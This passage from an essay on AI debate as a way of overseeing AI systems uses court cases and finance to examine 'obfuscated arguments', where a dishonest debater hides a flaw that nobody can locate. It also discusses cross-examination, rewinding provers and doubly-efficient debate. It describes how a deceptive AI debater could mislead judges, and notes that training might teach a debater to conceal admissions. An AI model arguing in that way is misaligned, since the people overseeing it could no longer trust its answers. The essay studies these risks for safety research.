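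The trial judge refused the request, but the appeal judges gave the defence access to Cybergenetics' code and its records of tests, bugs and changes, on condition that the defence keep them confidential. Eighteen courts had already turned down similar requests about TrueAllele. The New Jersey judges gave those rulings little weight because the earlier courts had relied largely on Perlin's testimony and on validation studies that never examined the code. Seven of the 36 studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of those seven. State lawyers asked the court to reconsider, according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*.

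Even by Perlin's estimate, the case seems not to meet condition 3, that the argument is too long to search. Eight and a half years is about 17,000 working hours, which a hundred reviewers could get through in about a month. Conditions 2 and 5 may well hold, since a single bad line could spoil the result, and a sound program and a subtly broken one both print a plausible number.

Condition 1 fails because nobody had shown that TrueAllele was wrong about Pickett. His lawyers argued that long programs contain mistakes and that no outsider had checked this one, while Perlin believed in his program. An innocent defendant who had never been near the revolver would know that the program's answer was misleading without being able to fault any line of it, much as Barnes trusted the impossibility of perpetual motion over the Bernoulli argument. But the prosecutor would not know this, and a guilty defendant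 would claim to know it too.

We also cannot tell whether condition 4 held. If a company lets nobody look for an error, the fact that nobody has found one is weak evidence of how hard it would be to find.

### The undisclosed function in New York's program

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner wrote its own program for difficult DNA samples, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and an outsider did get to examine its code. Police had found two guns in an apartment where Kevin Johnson was staying. FST gave a likelihood ratio of 156 for the DNA on one gun and 66 million for the other, according to Route Fifty's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence* (2017). Valerie Caproni, the federal judge in the case, was the first to make the laboratory give its code to the defence. She ruled in July 2016 that the code was relevant but barred the defence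 from sharing it, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. She lifted that restriction in October 2017 at the request of ProPublica, an investigative news organisation.

Adams reviewed this code too, and found a function that the published descriptions of FST did not mention. When certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97, the program removed a row from its table. This dropped some loci from the calculation without any notice to the user.

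Leaving out one locus can greatly change the overall likelihood ratio, which is the product of the ratios for the separate loci. Suppose that one locus fits the suspect badly and gives a ratio of 0.01, while the others together give a ratio of 1,000 in favour of the view that he contributed DNA. The overall ratio is then 10, which is weak evidence. If the program drops the locus that fits badly, it reports 1,000.

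Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues later ran FST on 439 samples for *The Right To Confront Your Accuser* (2019). The function dropped data in 104 of them (23.7%) and pushed the results towards falsely including people whose DNA was not in the sample. At that rate, any ten samples have about a 93% chance of including at least one that triggers it. The laboratory must have triggered it often in ordinary use, but nothing in the output revealed it. Earlier validation could not be relied on to catch it either. *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019) examines seemingly minor changes made to FST after its validation. The laboratory eventually stopped using the program.

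FST meets condition 2, and before the review it met condition 5. It fails conditions 3 and 4, because a reviewer with the code could find the function. It also fails condition 1, because people learned that FST was unreliable by finding the flaw, whereas an honest debater knows that an obfuscated argument is wrong without finding the flaw. After the function was found, somebody still had to work out whether it had affected the figures for Johnson's guns.

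### When a test shows that the output is wrong

STRmix, a competing DNA program, is a closer example of a flaw that was known before it was located. The New Jersey judges in *Pickett* acknowledged that testing revealed its errors before anyone found them by reading the code. If you run a program on a sample whose contributors you already know and get an impossible answer, you know the program has a fault, but not yet where it is. Until someone locates it, the program's developers and critics may both be in the honest debater's position.

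Programmers have good ways of finding the fault, however. They can stop a program partway through and inspect the values it has calculated so far. Suppose another team has written a correct version that calculates the same quantities in the same order. If the two versions agree at the halfway point, the fault lies in the second half, and eighteen such halvings would narrow 170,000 lines to one. Real programs loop and branch, so the search is messier, but it works because somebody can check the answer for each half, as in the debate about counting primes but not in the RSA-2048 example.

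The seriousness of the errors in STRmix is disputed. Two software experts, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, told the *Pickett* judges that reviewers had found at least 13 coding faults, one of which affected 60 criminal cases and required new likelihood ratios in 24 of them. STRmix's developers, who have an interest in the matter, replied that some of the statements about the program in that case were incorrect (STRmix, 2021).

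The argument resumed in *State v. Caneiro*, a later New Jersey prosecution in which the defence challenged STRmix itself. In its brief, the State denied that reading the code had ever revealed catastrophic errors and accused Heimdahl of misciting a newspaper article. It also complained that most of the defence experts had never tried the program, and relied on how many times the program had been tested on samples with known answers. The trial court denied the defence motion in an order of about 200 pages, which New Jersey Courts published.

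*Caneiro* is a better comparison than *Pickett* because the dispute had moved on from secrecy to how much weight a clean testing record deserves. That depends on how often a fault would appear. If a fault affects one sample in a hundred, there is only a 5% chance that 300 tests would all miss it, but if it affects one in ten thousand, that chance rises to 97%. Heimdahl and Matthews had similarly argued that TrueAllele's correct results on tested samples do not rule out errors on others.

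But *Caneiro* still lacks condition 1. A program's past errors and successful tests are evidence for and against another error, but neither shows that its answer in this case is wrong.

### Toyota's throttle software

In the litigation over Toyota cars, some drivers said they knew from the start that their cars were at fault. They reported that the cars had sped up without their touching the accelerator, and that braking had not stopped them. If those reports were accurate, the fault existed whether or not anyone could find it.

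When owners sued Toyota over the lost value of their cars, its lawyers asked a federal judge, James Selna, to dismiss the case because the owners had not identified a defect. He tentatively refused, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Judge will allow Toyota lawsuit to proceed* (2010). At that stage he had to decide only whether the allegations, if true, could make Toyota liable.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had meanwhile brought in NASA's engineers, who reported their findings in NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011). According to Auto Remarketing's *Fed on Toyota*, they examined the electronic circuits and analysed more than 280,000 lines of code. The U.S. Department of Transportation quoted Michael Kirsch, a NASA engineer, as saying they had found "no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large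 unintended accelerations." The regulator had identified only mechanical causes: accelerator pedals that stuck or became trapped.

The strength of this evidence depends on how likely such a review was to find a fault if there was one. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the electronics could cause these events. If the review had a 90% chance of catching a real cause, a clean result should lower your estimate to about 9%. If it had only a 10% chance, your estimate should still be about 47%. Barnes and Christiano's proviso to condition 5 depends on the same question.

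The plaintiffs' lawyers hired Michael Barr, an expert in embedded software, which runs inside machines. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr (2013) wrote that he had led seven engineers in reviewing Toyota's code since January 2012. He and another software expert, Philip Koopman, testified in *Bookout v. Toyota*, an Oklahoma case about the crash of a 2005 Camry.

Some of their evidence was about the software's general quality. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reports that the code had more than 10,000 global variables, which any part of the software can read or change, while the academic standard is zero. Koopman testified that he didn't need to see all 10,000 to know that this was a problem. Barr argued in his slides that the code contained bugs that could cause unintended acceleration, and that measures of its quality predicted more bugs. This kind of argument supports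 the claim that there is a fault somewhere without identifying the one that caused the crash.

Barr did go on to name a suspected cause. The engine computer ran several tasks, separate pieces of software that share the processor, and one can stop while the others continue. He concluded that the crash had more likely than not happened after one task, known publicly only as Task X, stopped. Koopman (2014) later described physical evidence as well, 150 feet of skid marks, which he took to mean that the throttle was open while the driver was braking. The jury found against Toyota.

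Barr described a way the software could have failed and gave his opinion that it probably had failed that way. Whether he tied a defect to the crash depends on whether such an opinion counts as a link, since nobody could rerun the computer's last seconds in that car. Ladkin read part of the testimony within weeks of the trial and wrote in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)* (2013) that he could not get a clear idea of what the code inspection had identified. An engineer writing in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) reviewed the trial materials and argued that the Task X theory was technically unsound. Plaintiffs had hired Barr, and several carmakers hired the engineer's company after his review.

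The number of possible failures made this harder to settle, because testers could not try them all. Koopman's slides include trial reporting that refers to the death of Task X together with other tasks. If a system has twenty tasks and any of them can die, there are more than a million combinations of dead and running tasks, before counting differences in when each one died or what the car was doing.

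In *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices* (2013), Judge Selna of the United States District Court for the Central District of California considered whether Ida St. John's claims against Toyota could go to a jury. St. John had stopped her Camry at a stop sign in front of a school. She testified that it accelerated when she lifted her foot off the brake, that braking did nothing, and that she went through the school yard and hit a brick column at the gymnasium entrance. Selna acknowledged that no single expert could both identify a defect and say that it had caused her crash. He held that the law did not require one expert to establish the whole causal chain, or require the plaintiff to identify a specific defect at all. He allowed her design defect claim to go to a jury, but not her manufacturing defect claim.

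Toyota's claim that its electronics were not to blame fits the five conditions better than the DNA programs do. A single fault could defeat the claim, so condition 2 holds. NASA's engineers and Barr's team both searched at length without finding an answer everyone accepted, so conditions 3 and 4 hold at least in their loose forms. Condition 5 may also hold, because a defective car could leave much the same wreck as a sound car whose driver pressed the wrong pedal.

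Condition 1 is again the difficulty. A driver who presses the accelerator by mistake may sincerely remember pressing the brake, so even a driver who is certain does not know that Toyota was wrong. The plaintiffs also lacked a fact about what happened in one car on one day, whereas in an obfuscated argument the missing flaw is somewhere in the argument itself. Reading the rest of the code could have revealed more ways for the throttle to open, but could not have shown which of them, if any, had happened.

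### The 1 in 73 million figure

An argument can do great damage in court even after someone has found its flaw. In November 1999, an English jury voted ten to two to convict Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons, who had each died suddenly within three months of birth. Part of the prosecution's case was a calculation by one of its witnesses, Professor Roy Meadow.

Meadow began with a figure from a large study of infant deaths. In a family like the Clarks, with none of three known risk factors, the chance of a cot death (a sudden infant death with no identified cause) was 1 in 8,543. He multiplied this figure by itself to get the chance of two, about 1 in 73 million. He compared this to backing an 80-to-1 outsider in the Grand National four years running and winning each time.

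The multiplication is valid only if one death in a family does not change the probability of another. This is doubtful because siblings share genes and surroundings. If an inherited condition raised the risk to 1 in 100 for a baby whose brother had died this way, the chance of two deaths would be about 1 in 850,000, or roughly 85 times Meadow's figure.

Jem Berry, a pathologist and one of the study's four editors, pointed out this error at the trial. The study warned that its figures did not account for other factors that might run in families. A second error was to treat the figure for two cot deaths as the probability that Clark was innocent. Even with a correct figure, the jury needed to compare the chance of two cot deaths with the chance of a mother murdering two babies, which is also very rare. The judges at Clark's first appeal, in 2000, accepted that the figure was no help in deciding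 whether these deaths were natural, but they upheld the convictions because they thought the rest of the evidence was overwhelming.

In *Clark, R v* (2003), the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions for another reason, the failure to disclose test results. Alan Williams, the pathologist who examined the younger boy, Harry, had sent samples to be tested for infection. The laboratory found a potentially lethal bacterium at several sites, including the fluid around the brain and spine, which is normally sterile. Williams believed he could discount the results and told neither side's lawyers about them. The jury nearly uncovered them by asking, "Are there blood tests for Harry?" Williams returned to the witness box and gave answers that were accurate but left out the results.

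After campaigners for Clark found the results in hospital records, another pathologist concluded that Harry had most likely died of infection. Other doctors disagreed, but the judges decided that the jury should have been able to consider the evidence. They added that if the statistics had been fully argued, they would probably have allowed the appeal on that ground alone, because Meadow's figure very likely made two natural deaths seem far rarer than they are.

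Clark's case meets condition 2 and little else. Meadow's argument had two steps, and an expert identified the faulty one in front of the jury. The appeal judges still suspected that Meadow's figure had a major effect on the verdict. Locating a flaw helps only if the fact-finder understands how much depends on it. Unlike a forgotten memo, the hidden bacteriology results were known to Williams, who also knew where to find them.

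### Bad assets that buyers cannot find

Software bugs and bad statistics are hard to find only in a practical sense. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes flaws in finance that are hard to find in the strict sense used for RSA-2048. The paper is about derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a collection of loans.

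Their simplest example is a contract containing a 1,000-digit number. The contract pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, matches the last digit of one of the number's factors. A seller can choose two large factors, multiply them and estimate the contract's value. A buyer who sees only the 1,000-digit number has no practical way to estimate it. This resembles Barnes and Christiano's RSA-2048 example, except that the seller knows the factors.

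Nobody sells such a contract, but Arora and colleagues show that a bank could get the same effect with products closer to those in real markets. Suppose a bank owns many classes of loans, where one class might be mortgages to borrowers in one state with similar credit scores. Some classes are lemons, in which every loan will default. In the others, each loan has an even chance of defaulting. The bank knows which classes are lemons, but the buyers know only roughly how many to expect. The bank divides the loans among many pools. For each pool, it sells a product that pays a fixed sum unless too many of the pool's loans default.

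If a pool contains 100 ordinary loans, about 50 will default. A product that pays nothing when more than 60 default will fail about 2% of the time. If the bank replaces ten of these loans with lemons, the expected number of defaults rises only to 55, but the product fails about 12% of the time. The bank can do this to some of the pools, leave slightly fewer lemons in the rest, and charge the price of an unrigged set for one that is worth less. Arora and colleagues call the rigged pools a "boobytrap".

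A buyer with unlimited computing power could expose the trap by checking every possible set of lemon classes to see whether any set turned up suspiciously often in the same group of pools. With 1,000 classes and 20 lemons, there are more than 10^41 sets to check. The task amounts to finding a small, unusually dense cluster of connections in a large network, and computer scientists believe that no fast method can do this when somebody has hidden the cluster well.

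On that assumption, buyers with realistic computers cannot distinguish a rigged set of pools from one the bank assembled at random. This meets condition 5 more strongly than any of the court cases does. Honest sellers are harmed too, because a bank probably has no simple way to prove that its pools contain no trap. In some versions of the model, buyers cannot prove that the seller rigged the pools even after seeing which loans defaulted. Arora and colleagues describe products that would resist tampering in their simple setting, but these require the seller to give up the vulnerable design.

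Condition 3 holds in its strict form too. Condition 2 fits less well, because the fault is a pattern across many pools, and each pool may look normal on its own. Condition 4 holds for the buyers but not for the bank, which chose where to put the lemons. Condition 1 is also one-sided, because the bank knows that its claim of random selection is false, while the buyers may only suspect it.

Arora and colleagues proved this for a model and did not claim to have found a bank doing it. They doubted that historical data would show whether anyone had done it, partly because there is no public record of firms' derivative trades.

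Their model would come close to meeting all five conditions with one change. Suppose the employee who rigged the pools deleted the list of lemon classes and left the bank, and years later the bank and the buyers found an email in which he boasted about the trap. Both sides would then know that the selection was not random, but neither could show where the trap was. However, a court that had read the email would hardly need to locate the trap.

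## Can subpoenas and perjury penalties expose a flaw that nobody can locate?

The buyers of those rigged pools could use a subpoena to get the email. A subpoena is an order to testify or hand over documents, and a court can punish anyone who ignores it. Before trial, lawyers can also take depositions, in which they question witnesses under oath and on the record. A witness who lies risks prosecution for perjury. AI debate in its basic form has none of these tools. With them, an honest side could force the author of an obfuscated argument to reveal the flaw only if the author knew where it was.

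### What questioning can extract

In the brake case, a deposition could save most of the 20,000 hours of reading. The plaintiff's lawyer asks an engineer whether anyone tested the brakes and where the results went, and the engineer remembers a memo from a particular spring. If nobody at the company remembers it, a subpoena to the outside laboratory named on the invoice might produce the laboratory's copy. In both cases, someone remembers the missing fact or has a record of it.

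The dishonest debater in the RSA-2048 example has no such fact to reveal. If it had to answer every question truthfully and hand over everything it had written, the honest debater would get the result of the primality test, the number X and the reason for choosing it, but not a factor. If asked which of the two claims was false, the dishonest debater would truthfully answer that it didn't know.

The dishonest debater would still have to admit to the judge that it knew the number was composite. So compelled testimony can reveal that someone is defending a conclusion they know to be false, even when it can't reveal which step is wrong.

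### What counts as perjury

The U.S. Code's *Perjury* (2024) makes it a crime to take an oath to tell the truth and then wilfully state something material that you do not believe. The maximum sentence is five years in prison (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Section 1621, the older and broader of the two main offences, has a traditional two-witness requirement, so one person's word against the defendant's is not enough. Section 1623, which covers false statements in federal court proceedings, drops that requirement. Congress added section 1623 in 1970, and it removed some of the problems of proof in "these difficult prosecutions," according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury*.

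Neither offence covers a lawyer's arguments. A lawyer who tells the jury in a closing speech that the brakes are safe is not under oath or giving evidence, although professional rules forbid lawyers from knowingly misleading a court.

A witness can also mislead people without committing perjury. Samuel Bronston testified in 1966 at a bankruptcy hearing for his film company. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. Both answers were true, but Bronston had also kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and had written cheques on it totalling more than $180,000. A jury convicted him of perjury, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973).

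Chief Justice Burger accepted that Bronston may have been shrewdly evading the question. But perjury covers what a witness states, not what the statement implies. The lawyer could have cleared up the matter with one more question, and it was the questioner's job "to pin the witness down to the specific object of the questioner's inquiry." Burger also worried that a broader offence would discourage people from testifying, since even earnest witnesses often give answers that don't quite fit the question.

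This leaves less room for trickery than it might seem. The trial judge gave the example of someone who enters a store 50 times in a day and, when a lawyer asks how many times, says five. Burger doubted that "five" was even technically true. It responds directly to the question, so it gives the lawyer no reason to ask another.

Witnesses who falsely claim not to remember can commit perjury too. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases* explains that prosecutors must prove that the witness once knew the fact and still remembered it when testifying. They may rely on circumstantial evidence, such as the witness's recall of other events from the same time. Similar evidence could count against a debater who had found the flaw in its own argument and denied it. But in a genuine obfuscated argument, a debater who says it doesn't know which step is wrong is telling the truth.

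### How often prosecutors charge it

Federal perjury cases are rare. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Criminal Defendants Commenced (Excluding Transfers), by Offense* lists 16 perjury defendants in the year to September 2021, 11 in each of the next two years, 8 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. The 10 in 2025 were about one in 7,900 of that year's 79,029 federal criminal defendants.

Sentencing records also show few perjury cases. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Individuals Sentenced Under Each Chapter Two Guideline* shows that the guideline covering perjury applied to 18 people in fiscal 2025 and was the main guideline for 13 of them. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement records, shows only two prosecutions under section 1621 in its fiscal 2026 figures, which run to May.

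These numbers understate the risk of lying under oath, because prosecutors can bring other charges. The U.S. Courts table also lists 187 defendants for obstruction of justice and 325 for false statements in 2025, though many of those false statements probably had nothing to do with testimony. The U.S. Sentencing Commission counts 1,355 people whose recommended sentences rose in fiscal 2025 because they had obstructed justice, which can include lying at their own trials. State prosecutors also bring perjury cases, and a witness whose lie is discovered may lose the lawsuit.

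Perjury prosecutions may be rare because the threat of punishment keeps witnesses honest or because lies are hard to prove, so we can't tell from their number how well the penalty works. An AI developer would not be limited by a shortage of prosecutors, since it could automatically penalise every lie it detected, but it would still have to distinguish lies from sincere mistakes.

### Swearing to 1,024 steps

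An expert could sincerely swear to each of the 1,024 final steps in the formal-logic argument separately, even though exactly one is false, because each step has a 99.9% chance of being true. One of the sworn statements would be false, but the expert would believe it, so there would be no perjury. The other side's lawyer could ask 1,024 further questions and find no evasive answers, because the expert would answer each one honestly.

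The conclusion is the only statement the expert knows to be false. Swearing to it would be perjury, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the expert didn't believe it. Evidence that the conclusion is false would not be enough, because sincere experts are often wrong. The prosecutor would also need evidence of what the expert believed, such as an email admitting that the brakes were dangerous.

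A careful party could avoid even this risk. It could hire 20 experts and ask each to testify to about 50 steps without considering the conclusion. Every witness would believe their own testimony, and the party's lawyer, who is not under oath, would put the steps together in the closing speech.

Section 1623 comes close to covering a falsehood that nobody can locate. If a witness makes two or more sworn statements so inconsistent that one must be false, the prosecutor doesn't have to specify which one. Suppose our expert swore to all 1,024 steps and, in a different case, swore that the conclusion was false. At least one of those 1,025 statements must be false, so in principle the provision might apply. However, a witness has a defence if they believed each statement when they made it, and our expert did.

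Fraud law may be a better model than perjury law. Burger pointed out that it goes further in punishing people who mislead with literally true statements. A fraudster usually chooses and arranges the statements, whereas a witness answers someone else's questions. Someone who makes an obfuscated argument is more like the fraudster, because they decide how to divide each claim.

An AI developer could take the same approach and penalise a debater for the overall impression it tried to create, but would still need to show that the debater knew the impression was false. If the honest debater could show this during the debate, the judge would already have a good reason to reject the argument. The penalty would help only if the evidence turned up afterwards and the prospect of this deterred the debater from cheating.

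### Drafts and reckless experts

Discovery might provide such evidence by showing how an expert built the argument. If the expert had followed Barnes and Christiano's recipe, early drafts might show that the expert first divided the problem one way, rejected that division because a reader could easily check both halves, and then chose a division that nobody could check. A judge who saw those drafts would distrust the argument even without knowing which step was wrong.

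But since 2010, Rule 26(b)(4) has shielded draft expert reports and most communications between lawyers and experts in US federal courts. An opponent can question the expert under oath about the final report but usually can't get the documents that would best show how it was developed.

Drafts might not show whether an expert was honest. An honest expert who already believes a conclusion may also try several ways of explaining it and abandon some of them. The judge would need to know why the expert abandoned them, and few people would write down that they dropped a version because it was too easy to check.

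Unlike US perjury law, English contempt law covers experts who are reckless about the truth, meaning that they vouch for a statement without caring whether it is true (*Liverpool Victoria v. Zafar*, 2019). A debater can build an obfuscated argument without finding out whether its own answer is false, and can then truthfully deny having lied. A penalty for recklessness could still apply to it for not having checked.

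The penalty would have to apply to the conclusion, though, because vouching for a single step that is 99.9% likely to be true is hardly reckless. And a rule strict enough to punish anyone who hadn't verified the whole argument would also punish the honest physicist who relies on concepts learned over many years. Burger's concern about discouraging witnesses would then apply to AI debate, which would lose completeness because honest debaters would stop defending true answers they couldn't fully verify.

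### Questioning copies of a debater

AI developers can question an earlier copy of a debater, as in the cross-examination rules of Barnes and colleagues, whereas no court can do this to a witness. The questioner picks one of its opponent's past statements, and a copy of the opponent from just after that statement has to answer. The questioner can ask the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time.

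A debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside shows why this helps with ambiguity. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and water spills over the side of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and air together. The ice alone displaces more water after the air escapes, but only an increase in the total displacement would imply a spill, and the total doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could adopt whichever meaning protected the step that the honest debater attacked.

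A copy from the start of the debate has to choose a meaning without knowing which step the honest debater will attack. If it says it meant the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the inference to a spill. If it says it meant the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The lawyer questioning Bronston could have done something similar by asking him whether he had ever had a personal account.

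In theory, cross-examination makes debate much more powerful. Barnes and colleagues prove that it expands the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. The proof assumes that each debater can predict how the other's copies would answer.

The practical difficulties are greater. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the researchers suggested teams of two. One partner would wait outside, then answer the question after seeing only the earlier part of the debate and the team's notes. They had not tested this. For AI systems, they worried that training might never settle on a stable strategy, because a debater would want to be unpredictable to its opponent but agree with its own copies, and the opponent is also a copy.

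Cross-examination helped with ambiguity because the dishonest debater controlled what its words meant. Once it committed to a meaning, the flaw was in a definite place, and an opponent with the same knowledge could find it. In an obfuscated argument, the meaning is already clear. The debater can commit to all 1,024 steps in advance, and every copy of it can give the same answers about them, but nobody is closer to knowing which step is false.

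Barnes and colleagues illustrate the remaining problem with a counting task. The debaters can count exactly how many numbers in a short interval pass some test, but for longer intervals they can only estimate. They also know the true total for one very long interval. The dishonest debater claims a total that is slightly too high and has to divide it between the two halves of the interval. It estimates each half and adds half of the excess to each estimate. It then divides each half the same way, so the excess in each piece keeps shrinking.

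Suppose the claimed total is eight too high, and 13 rounds of halving would produce 8,192 short intervals. If the counts for eight of these intervals are each one too high, the other 8,184 counts are correct. An honest debater who must guess which half to challenge in each round will reach a wrong count about once in 1,024 debates. Copies of the dishonest debater can't help, because they have only the same estimates.

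### Letting one debater read the other's reasoning

In 2025, Irving suggested a more direct form of discovery, in which a debater can see its opponent's reasoning or the text the opponent is working from. He thinks that if the two systems are similar, the opponent should not be able to hide anything. This would be like legal discovery without the protection for drafts.

The idea depends heavily on the systems being similar. A stronger system could write reasoning that a weaker one could read but not follow, just as a lawyer can obtain an engineer's notes without understanding them. The reasoning also has to appear where the other debater can read it.

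Shared access would work well against a secret that somebody is keeping, like the bacteriology results in Sally Clark's case. It can't reveal where a flaw is if neither debater knows. The honest debater might still find a passage in which its opponent admitted that the answer was wrong, and show it to the judge. But if debaters lost whenever they wrote such passages, training might teach them to stop writing admissions without teaching them to stop cheating.

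### Rewinding a prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which a weak verifier questions a single powerful AI system, the prover, which may be dishonest. The method doesn't need an honest opponent. The verifier saves a snapshot of the prover's state, asks a question, restores the snapshot and asks another, so the prover answers each question with no memory of the others.

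One of their examples could come from a lawsuit. An AI system reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports which laws the company has broken. A human expert could check the report by reading everything, but this would be too expensive. The verifier wants to reach a reliable answer while consulting the expert only a few times. In outline, the method works like this:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and fixes a coded record of it. The record includes the answer that the prover claims the expert would give to each question along the way.
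2. The verifier asks for a few entries in the record. Before each request, it restores the prover to the moment when it fixed the record.
3. From these entries, the verifier tests whether the conclusion follows from the claimed answers.
4. The verifier picks some of the claimed answers at random and asks the expert whether they are right.

Without rewinding, a dishonest prover could invent each entry to fit the ones it had already revealed. Rewinding prevents this because the prover never knows what else the verifier has asked. This protection fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that rewinding doesn't erase.

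Courts get part of this benefit by questioning witnesses separately. A judge can keep one witness out of the courtroom while another testifies, so the excluded witness can't adapt their story to that testimony. Guan and colleagues compare rewinding with a similar arrangement in which several provers can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate during questioning. They prove that a verifier who can rewind one prover can do anything a verifier with separated provers can do, just as reliably.

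Two separate provers can also replace a rewindable one, but this makes the check much weaker. The verifier asks the first prover all its questions, then asks the second prover one of them, chosen at random, and rejects the claim if the two answers differ. If the first prover changes only one of 100 answers, this comparison will expose it only one time in 100. Human witnesses have a further advantage over a rewound prover because they remember their depositions when they testify at trial.

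Separate questioning exposes stories that change, but an obfuscated argument can stay the same. Two experts who sincerely believe the same 1,024 steps will agree about all of them. The method of Guan and colleagues can detect even one false step of calculation without anyone knowing where it is. The record is written in a code that spreads the effect of an error widely, so checking a few entries is likely to reveal it. However, the prover has to carry out the full computation first, so the method can't be used to check an argument too large for anyone to complete.

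The verifier also can't use the code to check whether the expert would have given the answers that the prover claims. It can only check those answers at random in the last step, and random checks are as weak against a single wrong answer here as they were with the 1,024 steps. Guan and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust, meaning that its conclusion stays the same if up to a certain fraction of the expert's answers are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues impose a related restriction, stability, on prover-estimator debate.

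If that fraction is 10%, the prover can reach a false conclusion only by giving wrong answers to more than 10% of the expert's questions. Eighteen random checks would then miss every wrong answer at most about 15% of the time, and the verifier could repeat the process to reduce that risk. But if one wrong answer among 1,024 can reverse the conclusion, the verifier must check all 1,024 under Guan and colleagues' formula.

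They tested the method on a task where many individual errors would not change the final answer. A simple classifier guessed which handwritten digit was in an image after seeing six of its pixels, and a majority vote combined up to 67 million of these guesses. The classifier was right only 59.4% of the time on random sets of pixels, but about 30% of the guesses would have had to change to reverse the result of a typical majority vote. Even with 67 million guesses, the verifier needed only about 80 checks.

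The researchers had chosen images for which the vote was not close. They also note that, for a simple majority vote, the verifier could have sampled a similar number of guesses without a prover. So the experiment is good evidence that the protocol can require little computation from the verifier when the computation being checked is robust, but not that many useful computations are robust. Legal questions often aren't robust. A single forgotten memo can show that a manufacturer knew about a defect, and rewinding the prover would not make a random check any more likely to find it.

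## What do time and outside evidence add?

If random checks are too weak to find one false step among 1,024, the honest side could read every step. Lawsuits often allow enough time for this. Experts can spend months on the other side's material, write reports and respond to each other's reports, and the loser can appeal. Barr's team worked on Toyota's code for more than a year. Sally Clark lost her first appeal in 2000 but won her second in 2003.

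### How far reading time goes

Suppose a reviewer needs an hour to check each step. At 2,000 working hours a year, one person can check 1,000 steps in half a year, but a million steps would take 500 years. A rich party could hire a hundred reviewers and finish the million steps in five years. They would need 5,000 years to check a billion steps.

The dishonest side can lengthen an argument much faster than anyone can read it. In the formal-logic construction, each extra level doubles the number of final steps. With ten times as long, the honest side can check ten times as many steps, but the dishonest side can multiply the steps by 16 by adding four levels. Extra time therefore helps most when the argument has a fixed length, as it does once an expert has put it in a written report.

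The reviewer also has to recognise the flaw on reaching it. Suppose a reviewer notices a false step 90% of the time but wrongly objects to 1% of the sound ones. After 1,024 steps, the reviewer will probably have one good objection and about ten bad ones. A round of written replies can help sort them out. Even years of access may not be enough, however. Barnes and Christiano point out that people have believed some incorrect mathematical proofs for years.

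### Writing the whole argument down

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, propose an AI counterpart to the full written report. One of their examples is a long contract drafted by an AI system. A misplaced comma in a contract or a law can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but it would be far too expensive to have experts read every draft in full. In doubly-efficient debate, the AI systems do the reading and the human judge checks one step:

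1. One debater writes out every step of its argument.
2. The other debater names a step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier material that the step relies on.
3. The judge reads only that step and that material. If the step is right, the first debater wins. If it is wrong, the second debater wins.

If a debater's argument is correct, the judge will find that any step the opponent picks is right. If it is wrong, an honest opponent can work through the whole problem itself and compare each step with what the first debater wrote. The two versions must differ somewhere, and the opponent tells the judge where. This works even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, because the error is still in the written argument.

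For an argument of T steps, each honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, somewhat more than doing the work once. The number of human judgements does not grow with T. The method is "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge can finish in a realistic amount of time. The 2018 theorem did not require this of the debaters.

AI systems could also read much faster than human experts. At one step per second, one system would check a million steps in about 12 days, and a thousand copies working in parallel would take about 17 minutes. But sixty levels of the formal-logic construction produce more than 10^18 final steps, which those thousand copies would need over 30 million years to check.

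A dishonest debater couldn't write out an argument of that size either, so doubly-efficient debate never has to deal with one, but an honest debater can't use one. Barnes accepted that writing everything down works for short arguments, and added that it is close to how she imagines people would run debate in practice. But this approach means giving up the hope that a short debate could settle a question whose full argument is too long to write out.

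Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. Their theorems cover only work that a human could check by reading all of it, given enough time. A very capable AI system may reach correct answers for which no written argument that a human could check in this way exists. They leave open whether an intermediate method could handle these answers while still giving the honest debater an efficient strategy.

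They also have a version for steps on which people disagree. In their example, an AI system reviews studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn, and estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in one study's methods. If its opponent disputes the estimate, the judge polls people. The first system wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

Like Guan and colleagues' method, this version works well only if small errors can't greatly change the conclusion. The judge's work still doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but with the paper's constants, the judge would need about 20 million opinions on the disputed step, even if the conclusion were no more sensitive to error than the individual estimates.

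### Rebutting and undercutting

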